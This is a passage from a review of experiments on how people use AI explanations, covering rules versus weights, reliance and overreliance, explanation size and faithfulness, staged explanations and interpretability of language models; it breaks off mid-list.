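This surprising result probably arises because the tree and the network differ. A rule gives an exact cut-off, which a list of weights does not, so a reader of the tree can see that a wine with 10% alcohol needs to pass 11% to reach the other branch. But passing that cut-off may not change the network's output. Rawshan and colleagues simulated readers who moved a property just past one of the tree's cut-offs. For wine, with the rules in view, these changes reversed the tree's output 61% of the time but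 the network's only 33% of the time. For simulated readers who used weights, the gap was much smaller, at about 56% against 50%.

The simulated readers of rules had thus used their explanation at least as well as the readers of weights, but the rules' cut-offs were in the wrong places. Actual participants with rules also made smaller changes than those with weights, which left them less room for error. The result therefore reflects the explanations' faithfulness as much as their ease of use. The man who was refused a loan would have the same problem if the bank's quarter-of-income rule only approximated its system. He might understand the rule, reduce his request to exactly $10,000 and be refused again. He would have done better with a less exact rule that included advice to leave a margin.

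### Accuracy against time

Readers also differ in how much effort they put into an explanation. Rawshan and colleagues listened to students thinking aloud. Some students multiplied each weight by the property's value and added up the results, at least roughly. Others looked at which properties were high or low, remembered which way each one counted, and judged by their overall impression. In the counterfactual trials, some just repeated a change they had made before.

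Rawshan and colleagues built these methods into CoXAM, a computer model of a person who uses explanations. The model assumes that people choose the method with the highest value:

V = U − γE[T]

U is the probability that the method gives the right answer, and E[T] is its expected time in seconds. The symbol γ is how much accuracy the reader would give up to save one second, so it is higher for a reader in a hurry.

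A reader who has learned both the rules and the weights for wine can choose which to use. In CoXAM's simulations with the explanation in view, judging the weights by impression was right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while following the rules was right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. The table shows the choice for two invented values of γ.

| Method | Patient reader (γ = 0.01) | Hurried reader (γ = 0.02) |
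|---|---|---|
| Judge the weights by impression | 0.755 − 0.112 = **0.643** | 0.755 − 0.224 = 0.531 |
| Follow the rules | 0.721 − 0.087 = 0.634 | 0.721 − 0.174 = **0.547** |

The patient reader uses the weights, while the hurried reader gives up 3.4 percentage points of accuracy to save 2.5 seconds. They would switch at a γ of about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points per second. On this view, the hurried reader accepts the lower accuracy because she has decided that the better answer is not worth the extra time, not because she has misunderstood anything.

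The model reproduced the groups' average scores closely in forward simulation (correlation 0.91) and less closely in the counterfactual trials (0.72). By the model's estimate, people in the rules group repeated an earlier change in about 43% of counterfactual trials. Repeating a change was quick but was the least accurate method.

Rawshan and colleagues inferred these choices from which version of the model best fitted the 340 participants' answers, and did not observe them directly. The times are also rough, because the model uses a fixed one second for each item read and two seconds for each calculation. Designers can still use the general point that people will choose a quicker method if an accurate one takes too long. It may therefore help more to do the multiplication for people than to explain how to do it.

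### Weights without a direction

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested one way to simplify a list of weights by leaving out part of it. Feature attributions show how much each property counted and which output it counted towards. Importance scores show only the properties that supported the system's output and how much each one counted, but not which output they counted towards.

In one study, 335 participants predicted an AI system's outputs for wines, areas of forest or people's incomes, with five properties in each case. They saw attributions, importance scores or no explanation. Results varied between the three topics, but people who could see attributions did significantly better than people without explanations and marginally better than people who could see importance scores. People who had practised with either kind of explanation also did better after it was hidden than people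 who had never had an explanation, which supports the idea that people can learn something lasting from these explanations.

The two kinds of explanation led people to reason differently. When Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model to the answers, everyone who had attributions in view, apart from those who seemed to answer at random, appeared to do the same thing, which was to weigh the bars on one side against the bars on the other. With importance scores, the methods diverged:

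- Between 37% and 39% worked out a direction for each property from earlier cases and then added up the scores.
- Between 18% and 37% looked at the most important properties and recalled cases with similar values.
- Between 22% and 35% ignored the explanation and relied on the same few properties every time.
- Between 3% and 7% looked for patterns in the scores alone, without considering the properties' values.

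Importance scores contain less information than attributions, but they left people with more to work out. In an earlier study with 20 students, one participant relied on the importance scores at first but stopped after finding that they often led to wrong answers.

Attributions have an advantage partly because of how the task is designed. If the bars for Type 1 outweigh the bars for Type 2, the system's output is usually Type 1, so a participant can get the answer by comparing the bars, without knowing anything about wine or why alcohol counts as it does. High scores with the bars in view show that people can make this comparison. Scores with the explanation hidden are better evidence of understanding. In that condition, only 32% to 65% of those who had practised with attributions were still adding up contributions, and the rest had gone back to relying on a few properties.

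### Is there a maximum size?

These experiments do not establish a number, such as five weights or seven rules, beyond which an explanation becomes too large. Lage and colleagues compared rule sets of two, five and ten lines, but their analysis assumes that each line adds the same amount of time, so it could not have revealed a sudden limit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that eight visible multipliers were worse than two, but tested nothing in between.

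In the comparison of rules and weights, increasing the number of weights from three to six had no significant effect, and neither did deepening the tree from two levels to three. Readers may have avoided the extra load. Several of the students who thought aloud said they looked only at the weights that made the biggest difference, and the deeper tree requires just one more comparison because a reader follows a single path. The groups were also small, with a minimum of 20 people for each combination of conditions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

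Rawshan and colleagues also used their CoAX model to predict how readers would do with one to nine properties. Simulated readers without an explanation did worse as the number of properties grew, while those with attributions did better, which illustrates why a single cap on size is unlikely to work. Nobody has yet tested these predictions on people. Making an explanation smaller can also do harm. Lage and colleagues cite research by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who found in 2013 that people needed fairly complete explanations of a recommendation system to form an accurate idea of how it worked.

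In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) recommend explaining decisions about tabular data with prototypes, which are typical cases or typical combinations of properties. They worry that programs produce too many prototypes for a lay reader, and call for experiments to establish a counterpart to Miller's "7 ± 2" for this kind of explanation.

Experiments on how the number of prototypes affects people's speed and accuracy would be valuable. Miller's figure is a poor guide to how many prototypes people can use, because prototypes stay on the screen and readers don't have to remember them. The result would also depend on the reader's task. She could probably search dozens of prototypes for the one that resembles her own case, much as she would scan a set of rules for the right line. Working out how five prototypes together produced an output would be much harder.

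Karolczak and Stefanowski also propose combining several properties into one unit, such as a "luxury property" defined by a floor area of at least 250 square metres, a short distance to the city centre and a recent year of construction. They expect this to reduce the load on working memory, but report no experiment. Results from Lage and colleagues suggest that whether it helps depends on the reader. Most people already know what a luxury property is, so the name could work as a chunk. A combination that only the system uses would be one more concept to learn, and would slow the reader by several seconds each time.

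Any number from the existing experiments would also come from an unusually capable group of readers. Lage and colleagues analysed the answers of only 367 of their 900 recruits, and Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 of 640 people in one experiment and 335 of 500 in the other. Screening removes people who rush through for the money, but it also removes people who tried and could not follow the explanation, and a bank or a clinic has to explain its decisions to them too.

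The tasks also differ from ordinary life because participants had no knowledge of their own to draw on. They sorted wines into meaningless types or fed aliens whose tastes they could not guess. The woman with the tight chest knows something about hearts and a great deal about her own symptoms. That knowledge could help her see quickly which part of an explanation applies to her, or it could lead her to read into the explanation what she already believes.

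## Do explanations help people decide when to trust an AI system?

The woman with the tight chest has to decide whether to follow the symptom checker's advice. She does not need to predict it, because she has already seen it. Researchers call her reliance appropriate if she accepts the advice when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. Rejecting correct advice is underreliance, the opposite of overreliance.

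An explanation can make people accept advice more or less often without improving their decisions. In an invented example, 100 people use a symptom checker that tells each of them either "See a doctor today" or "Wait", and it is right for 80 of them. Anyone who rejects the advice does the opposite, so people who reject wrong advice make the right decision.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
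|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Right decisions in total | 76 | 76 |

With the explanation, four more people accept right advice and four more accept wrong advice. Overall accuracy stays at 76%, but overreliance rises from 40% to 60%. If everyone followed the system's advice, 80 would decide correctly. An explanation that only persuades people can therefore raise accuracy whenever the system is more accurate than they are, and an experimenter could mistake that gain for a sign of understanding.

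Many experiments can't show whether an explanation just persuaded people or helped them judge when to trust the AI. About 45% of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) define reliance simply as adopting the AI's advice. Another 45%, mostly more recent, count how often people switch from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one.

It can also be sensible to accept advice that turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and the system 95%, always following the system is a good strategy that will occasionally fail. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it.

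### Persuasion without better judgement

Explanations seemed to help people in early experiments, but people given explanations were still no more accurate than the AI alone. In one experiment on nutrition, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same problem throughout the studies they reviewed. They ran their own experiments with an AI that was only about as accurate as the participants, so that blindly following it would not improve their accuracy.

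Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation for the AI's answer did not raise the score, which was 88%. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, such explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

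The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could get these cases right by themselves, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and become wary of it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, which helps only if they can find a better answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

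*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered more. In experiments with the same design, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

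These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The pattern across 420 papers was similar. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

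This time, people gained more from the AI when it gave explanations. But the gain was measured against people working alone, so it does not show that explanations helped anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones. People would also have gained more if explanations had merely led them to accept more advice from an AI that outperformed them. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without.

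Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think most experiments gave people no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. They re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. When participants got explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse with AI than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they got explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although this estimate comes from only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit.

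None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so the difference may have another cause. Feedback alone is not enough to make explanations useful. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and explanations still didn't help more than showing the AI's confidence alone.

People may also have missed useful information in the texts they read. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses Bansal and colleagues' data on reviews and an earlier study of deceptive texts. It estimates that explanations could have improved accuracy by roughly 10% in one study and 15% in the other if they had helped people use all the information in the texts.

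### When checking is cheap

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which used mazes in five experiments with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

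- Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, but not in the small or medium ones.
- Describing the path in words ("left, left, up") did not reduce overreliance in mazes of any size.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted wrong advice.
- People overrelied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

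Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, much as readers in the CoXAM model trade accuracy for time. Suppose a person solving a maze with an AI's help would spend up to 30 seconds checking its suggestion to raise her chance of being right from 80% to 95%. She will check if that means tracing a highlighted path for 10 seconds, but will accept the suggestion unchecked if it means following written directions for 60. In a tiny maze, she could find the exit herself in 10 seconds, so the highlighting saves her no time.

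The effort of checking an explanation could account for many of the disappointing results. When someone answers a question about a passage, reading the AI's argument may take as much effort as working out the answer. The effort also depends on the form of the explanation, since the highlighted path and the written directions contained the same information but were not equally easy to check.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to work out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but people can check a finished map just by looking at each border.

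Weights seldom allow this kind of check. The woman can see from the weight of 0.45 for chest tightness that the symptom counted heavily, but not whether she needs a doctor today. A passage from a medical guideline that gives the same advice for her symptoms would be much better evidence. On this view, her decision hardly depends on whether the explanation is faithful to the system's process, although that would matter to an engineer looking for faults.

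Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations. They judged that the explanation made the AI's answer verifiable in five of them, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other tests, people with the AI did not do better than both. In the remaining three, people with the AI did so, but they did just as well without the explanation.

The pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory almost perfectly, but they sorted the explanations after the results were known. They also count a quiz-game study among the five successes, while the earlier review they co-wrote with Bansal and colleagues counts it among the studies in which the AI did better alone. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because they varied how much effort checking took and measured the effect.

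### Making people think first

Sun identifies two main ways to reduce overreliance: getting users to consider the evidence for themselves and showing them how certain the system is. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of the first approach. In one, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

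The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants identified it correctly.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Designs that make people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
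| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also rejected more good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. That might be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice. For a symptom checker, it would depend on whether the wrong advice was to wait or to see a doctor unnecessarily.

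Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a company chooses the design that users say they prefer, those users could therefore do worse when the AI is wrong.

### Answers from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, mostly by giving reasons to believe them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o were right. All three models are now far behind the best.

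To measure how well people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

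In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues simulated wording that matched the model's internal probability by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. People then estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be correct. They did not answer more questions correctly themselves; they could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one.

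Long explanations might also wear people out, but the evidence is weaker than it can appear. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, argue that too much information makes people feel less in control until they disengage. They tested this with computer simulations, not human participants. Their model assumes that large amounts of information reduce the sense of control, so the simulated users' disengagement is unsurprising. They also give predictions to test on people, such as that those with more working memory will stay engaged longer.

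In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links to sources separately. They gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
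|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations made participants agree more with the AI system, Theta, whether its answers were right or wrong. Participants rated how well Theta justified its answers almost identically for right answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51). Explanations also made them less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% said they would ask one without an explanation and 28% with one.

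Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they did not, though those who clicked may already have been more careful. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the result would not apply to a system that invents sources.

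The best combination of sources and explanations depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, people were correct most often, about 53% of the time, when they saw sources without an explanation. If the model, Theta, had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been correct 71% of the time with sources alone and 77% with both. When a model is very accurate, encouraging people to accept its answers does more good on average, but the remaining errors are harder to catch.

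Contradictions in an explanation can help people notice that an answer is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. A newer model that writes more consistent explanations would give users fewer of these clues when it is wrong.

Some newer results are more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answering LSAT questions scored 72.5% with a language model's explanations, 55.5% with experts' explanations, 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer, and 47% when they saw the AI's probabilities. People who read the language model's explanations also recovered from the AI's wrong answers more often than the other groups, but still less than half the time.

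Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit from explanations on LSAT questions, but their explanations were at most two sentences long. A fuller argument may give readers more steps to check. Logic questions also suit this kind of help because the text contains everything a reader needs. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support.

For many real questions, people understand the explanation but cannot check the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) bases its user study on this situation, which it describes as the realistic one for language models. Similarly, the woman can follow every sentence of the paragraph about her heart but doesn't know enough medicine to notice if one is false.

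One remedy for overreliance is to give people evidence without a verdict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares kinds of information that could help people judge whether an AI's output is true. Its language-model explanations gave a verdict, and the paper suggests replacing them with the case for and against a claim. According to the paper, this should reduce overreliance but not eliminate it.

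### Who benefits

People who know a subject are more likely to notice that an answer is wrong and more likely to know the right one. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions, when people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so their changes made the results slightly worse.

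People who already know about a subject may also pay less attention to how an AI system explains itself. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a less common inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot gave one of three kinds of explanation or none. Which of these people saw made no significant difference to their trust in the migraine diagnosis, and only a marginally significant difference for temporal arteritis. The participants were healthy and had no decision to make, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether patients would follow the advice.

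People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos used a short questionnaire to split their participants into two halves by this trait. In the half that enjoyed thinking more, the think-first designs cut overreliance from 77% to 57%. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. It was harder to also choose the best replacement, and when the AI was wrong, only the half that enjoyed thinking more improved significantly at this.

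The think-first designs therefore mainly helped people who were already better at the task, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no similar difference in the hardest mazes, perhaps because a highlighted path made checking easy enough even for people who dislike effort.

The half of participants who benefited most from having to think first trusted and preferred the designs that showed the explanation at once, while the other half rated both kinds about equally. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might benefit from stricter designs and still accept them. The researchers also suggest using such designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve decisions, so that people don't have to stop and think every time.

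## What can be done when the true explanation is too large for a person?

The woman with the tight chest could judge the symptom checker's advice better if she knew exactly how the system produced it. But a large AI system may compute each output from millions or billions of numbers, more than anyone can follow, and an explanation small enough to follow may no longer describe the system.

To get a small explanation, designers often fit a simple model to imitate the complex one and then explain the simple model. In an invented example, the symptom checker is a large neural network that outputs either "See a doctor today" or "Wait". Its designers fit sets of if-then rules to its outputs for 1,000 users. The smallest set has one rule, which outputs "See a doctor today" if the user is over 50 and her chest tightens during exertion, and "Wait" otherwise. The table shows made-up figures for how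 often each set's output matches the network's.

| Imitation | All 1,000 users | The 100 users aged 50 or under with tightness during exertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rule | 82% | 40% |
| 6 rules | 91% | 75% |
| 40 rules | 98% | 96% |

The woman has a 45-year-old friend who smokes and has the same tightness. Using the single rule, she would predict that the network's output for her friend is to wait. But the network also factors in smoking, and its output is "See a doctor today". The set of six rules predicts this correctly because one of them covers younger smokers. The single rule agrees with the network in 82% of cases, but most of these are easy ones, such as people with a cold. It is wrong about 60 of the 100 people most like her friend.

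Forty rules are easier to use than they sound, because she can skip those that do not apply to her friend, as Lage and colleagues' participants did. This works only if the system's behaviour splits into a manageable number of cases. If every factor changes the effect of every other, each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of cases, so four questions give 16 cases and ten give 1,024.

### Using a simpler system

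The conflict disappears if the simple model makes the decisions itself, because its explanation is then exact. But the simple model is less accurate, and how much less varies a great deal. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) trained complex models on three datasets and compared them with simple formulas that multiply a few facts by fixed amounts and add the results.

For house prices in King County in the United States, the complex model missed the actual price by $132,500 on average, and the best simple formula missed it by $138,100. Many buyers would accept the extra $5,600 of error in return for knowing exactly how the formula reached its estimate. For heart disease, the complex model was correct about 85% of the time and the best simple formula about 71%. Using the simple formula would give patients about twice as many wrong results, which is a lot of accuracy to lose for a clear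 explanation.

### The truth and the whole truth

If the complex system is kept, a short explanation of it can be inaccurate or leave things out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call an explanation sound to the extent that its claims about the system are true ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth").

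Kulesza and colleagues built a system that recommended songs. It found listeners whose tastes were similar to a participant's, then used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to their recommendations and read explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones.

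| Version | Explanation of the song choice | Coverage of the rest of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Some of the real trees | Full | Three of the top four scores |
| Sound but incomplete | Some of the real trees | Little | Scores among the worst |
| Medium on both | One tree imitating the 100 | Partial | Mostly low scores |
| Complete but unsound | A tree with a single feature | Full | Second-highest average score, least trust |

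Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium one to work best. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness for understanding, but that oversimplifying reduces trust. One participant with the single-feature version could not understand why its explanations kept mentioning only loudness.

With four or five people per version, chance could easily have produced these rankings. The sessions also lasted up to two hours, with a researcher asking questions throughout, so people read far more carefully than they would at home. A more convincing result is that all 17 participants at some point assumed the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they had a complete list of its inputs. One asked whether the lyrics counted after reading the list several times.

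People may therefore draw false conclusions about whatever a short explanation leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations to reduce these errors. The symptom checker could, for example, follow its single rule with the case of a 45-year-old smoker who received the same advice.

### What people lose when they compress

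People leave things out of their own causal explanations too. "Smoking causes lung cancer" doesn't mention how many cigarettes a person smokes or how polluted the air is. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, propose a measure of what such a shortened claim loses:

information lost = I(detailed causes; effect) − I(compressed causes; effect)

Here I is the average amount of information, in bits, that someone gains about the effect by learning the values of the causes. Kinney and Lombrozo illustrate it with an invented insect, the Bricofly, whose larvae sometimes develop blue wings. In one version, 98% of larvae develop blue wings in a warm, humid tank, 70% in a warm, dry tank and 1% in a cold tank of either kind. If all four tanks are equally common, knowing both temperature and humidity gives about 0.69 bits of information about wing colour. Knowing only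 the temperature gives about 0.63 bits, so a model that ignores humidity loses about 0.06 bits.

In the first experiment, 450 people saw such figures and rated how good it would be to include certain claims in a summary. The table shows how many rated "a warm tank causes blue wings" above "a warm, humid tank causes blue wings".

| Blue wings in a warm, humid tank | Information lost | Preferred the shorter claim |
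|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 bits | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 bits | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 bits | 10% |

When humidity made no difference, participants rated the shorter claim higher on average, which fits people's general preference for simple explanations. As humidity mattered more, they became less willing to leave it out.

How much a loss matters also depends on what the person has to decide. In another experiment, participants stocked headache medicines for a pharmacy. The ingredient Reptol came in two types. Type 1 helped at least 85% of patients, while Type 2 helped 70%. Some participants had to stock anything that helped at least 50%, so the type made no difference to their choice. They rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the claim about Type 1. Participants who had to stock only what helped at least 80% clearly preferred the claim that named the type. More than half the recruits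 failed the comprehension checks, but the pattern was similar when Kinney and Lombrozo included everyone.

It also appeared when 400 other people summarised in their own words what they had learned. They wrote more compressed summaries when the detail they left out would not have affected their decision.

This suggests that an explanation should leave out whatever would not change what the reader does. If the woman only has to decide whether to see a doctor, the single rule omits nothing that matters to her own case, but it omits much of what she would need to advise her friend. The designer of the explanation has to guess which of these she will do, whereas Kinney and Lombrozo's participants knew their decision in advance. They had also seen all the data, so they could tell what the short claim omitted, which a user who sees only the short version cannot do.

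What an explainer leaves out also depends on their values. In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, Kinney and Lombrozo compare the claim that living in a neighbourhood with many families increases bicycle purchases with the claim that living in an affluent neighbourhood with many families does. Mentioning affluence may reveal how important wealth is to the speaker.

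### Layers that open on request

If a designer cannot know what each reader needs, the explanation can start small and let the reader open more. In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, participants looked at the sheet about the current song almost every time and seldom at the overview of the whole system. Yet half of those who referred to the overview described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. The researchers therefore suggested letting users start from a particular case and open the general account from there, but they did not test the idea.

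Many users would probably never open the second layer, just as most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked a link to a source. The second layer is therefore a poor place for anything that would change a reader's decision, but it suits detail that some readers want and the rest can safely skip.

### Explanations taught in stages

Teachers usually teach a complicated subject in stages. Physics students learn Newton's mechanics first and later learn how relativity changes it for very fast objects. Bo and colleagues apply the same idea to an AI system that predicts house prices. Their method, Incremental XAI, gives people a formula for ordinary houses, then shows only what to change in it for unusual ones.

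In their example, an ordinary house gains $95,000 for every additional 1,000 square feet of living area. For houses of 2,500 square feet or more, the explanation adds $120,000 to that amount, for a total of $215,000. The program leaves as many of the other amounts unchanged as possible, so people have less to learn than with two separate formulas.

Bo and colleagues measured how far each kind of explanation was from the AI system's own predictions. The median house cost $452,000.

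| Explanation | Average gap from the AI's prediction |
|---|---|
| One formula for all houses | $68,400 |
| A formula for ordinary houses plus changes for large ones | $53,800 |
| Separate formulas for ordinary and large houses | $48,500 |
| A new formula for each house | $32,400 |

The most faithful method is also the easiest to misuse. Its formula for one 1,500-square-foot house came within 0.1% of the AI's prediction, but it subtracted $18,000 for every 1,000 square feet of living area and $7,100 for each step up in building quality. The formula holds only for very similar houses, and a reader who applied it to others would conclude that bigger and better houses are cheaper. To learn about all the houses this way, the reader would need a new formula for nearly every one.

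Fourteen students tried several kinds of explanation while thinking aloud. Most liked that the formula varied between kinds of house, and one said it was unrealistic for a bathroom to add the same amount everywhere. The students found the staged version easier to remember than two separate formulas, as intended. They also thought it was more accurate, but it was slightly less accurate by Bo and colleagues' measure.

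Staging also has a limit that better teaching cannot remove. Even someone who remembered the staged formula perfectly would misjudge the AI's prediction by $53,800 on average, about 12% of the median price. Adding stages would reduce this error but give people more to learn.

### Teaching new concepts by example

An explanation can also be too large because the reader lacks a concept that would shorten it. A cardiologist needs only one idea, that the test was done too early, while a patient has to combine five facts. If an AI system has developed useful concepts of its own, people might be able to learn them and then follow explanations that would otherwise be too long.

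The best evidence that this can work comes from chess. AlphaZero, an AI system made by Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. The researchers selected positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four top grandmasters, without trying to put the concepts into words. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, all four grandmasters got better at finding its moves in others.

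The grandmasters could therefore handle new cases without a verbal explanation. But only four took part, and practice at this kind of puzzle could account for some of their improvement. Grandmasters can also relate a new pattern to the vast number they already recognise, which a beginner could not do.

Chess also made the teaching easier. AlphaZero reliably plays better than people, so its moves were worth learning, and a student's move in any position could be compared with AlphaZero's. Someone who learned a loan system's concepts this way could not be sure whether they were insights or mistakes.

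### How far this reaches for language models

Language models are much larger than the systems in these experiments and deal with almost any subject. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published graphs that trace how one of its models gets from a prompt to the next word. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path in the graph led through a node for Texas to the answer, Austin.

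The full graphs were too large to read, so the researchers pruned them, typically removing about nine-tenths of the nodes and losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounted for. They then grouped related nodes by hand and labelled each group. Even so, they reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took them a few hours. Each graph covers only one word or part of a word, so a reply of several hundred words would need hundreds of them. An expert who suspects a particular fault may find it with this method, but an ordinary user cannot use the method to check an answer.

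Many models generate reasoning text before answering. People may not be able to use this text as an explanation, even though it is already in words, because developers train models to reason in ways that improve the answers, whether or not people can follow them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the text that trains a model best is also the text that people find clearest.

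They trained four small language models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. The training examples contained one of four kinds of reasoning:

- The original reasoning of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- Summaries of that reasoning.
- Explanations of the answer, written afterwards on the basis of R1's reasoning.
- Short, correct steps that a program generated from the facts in the question.

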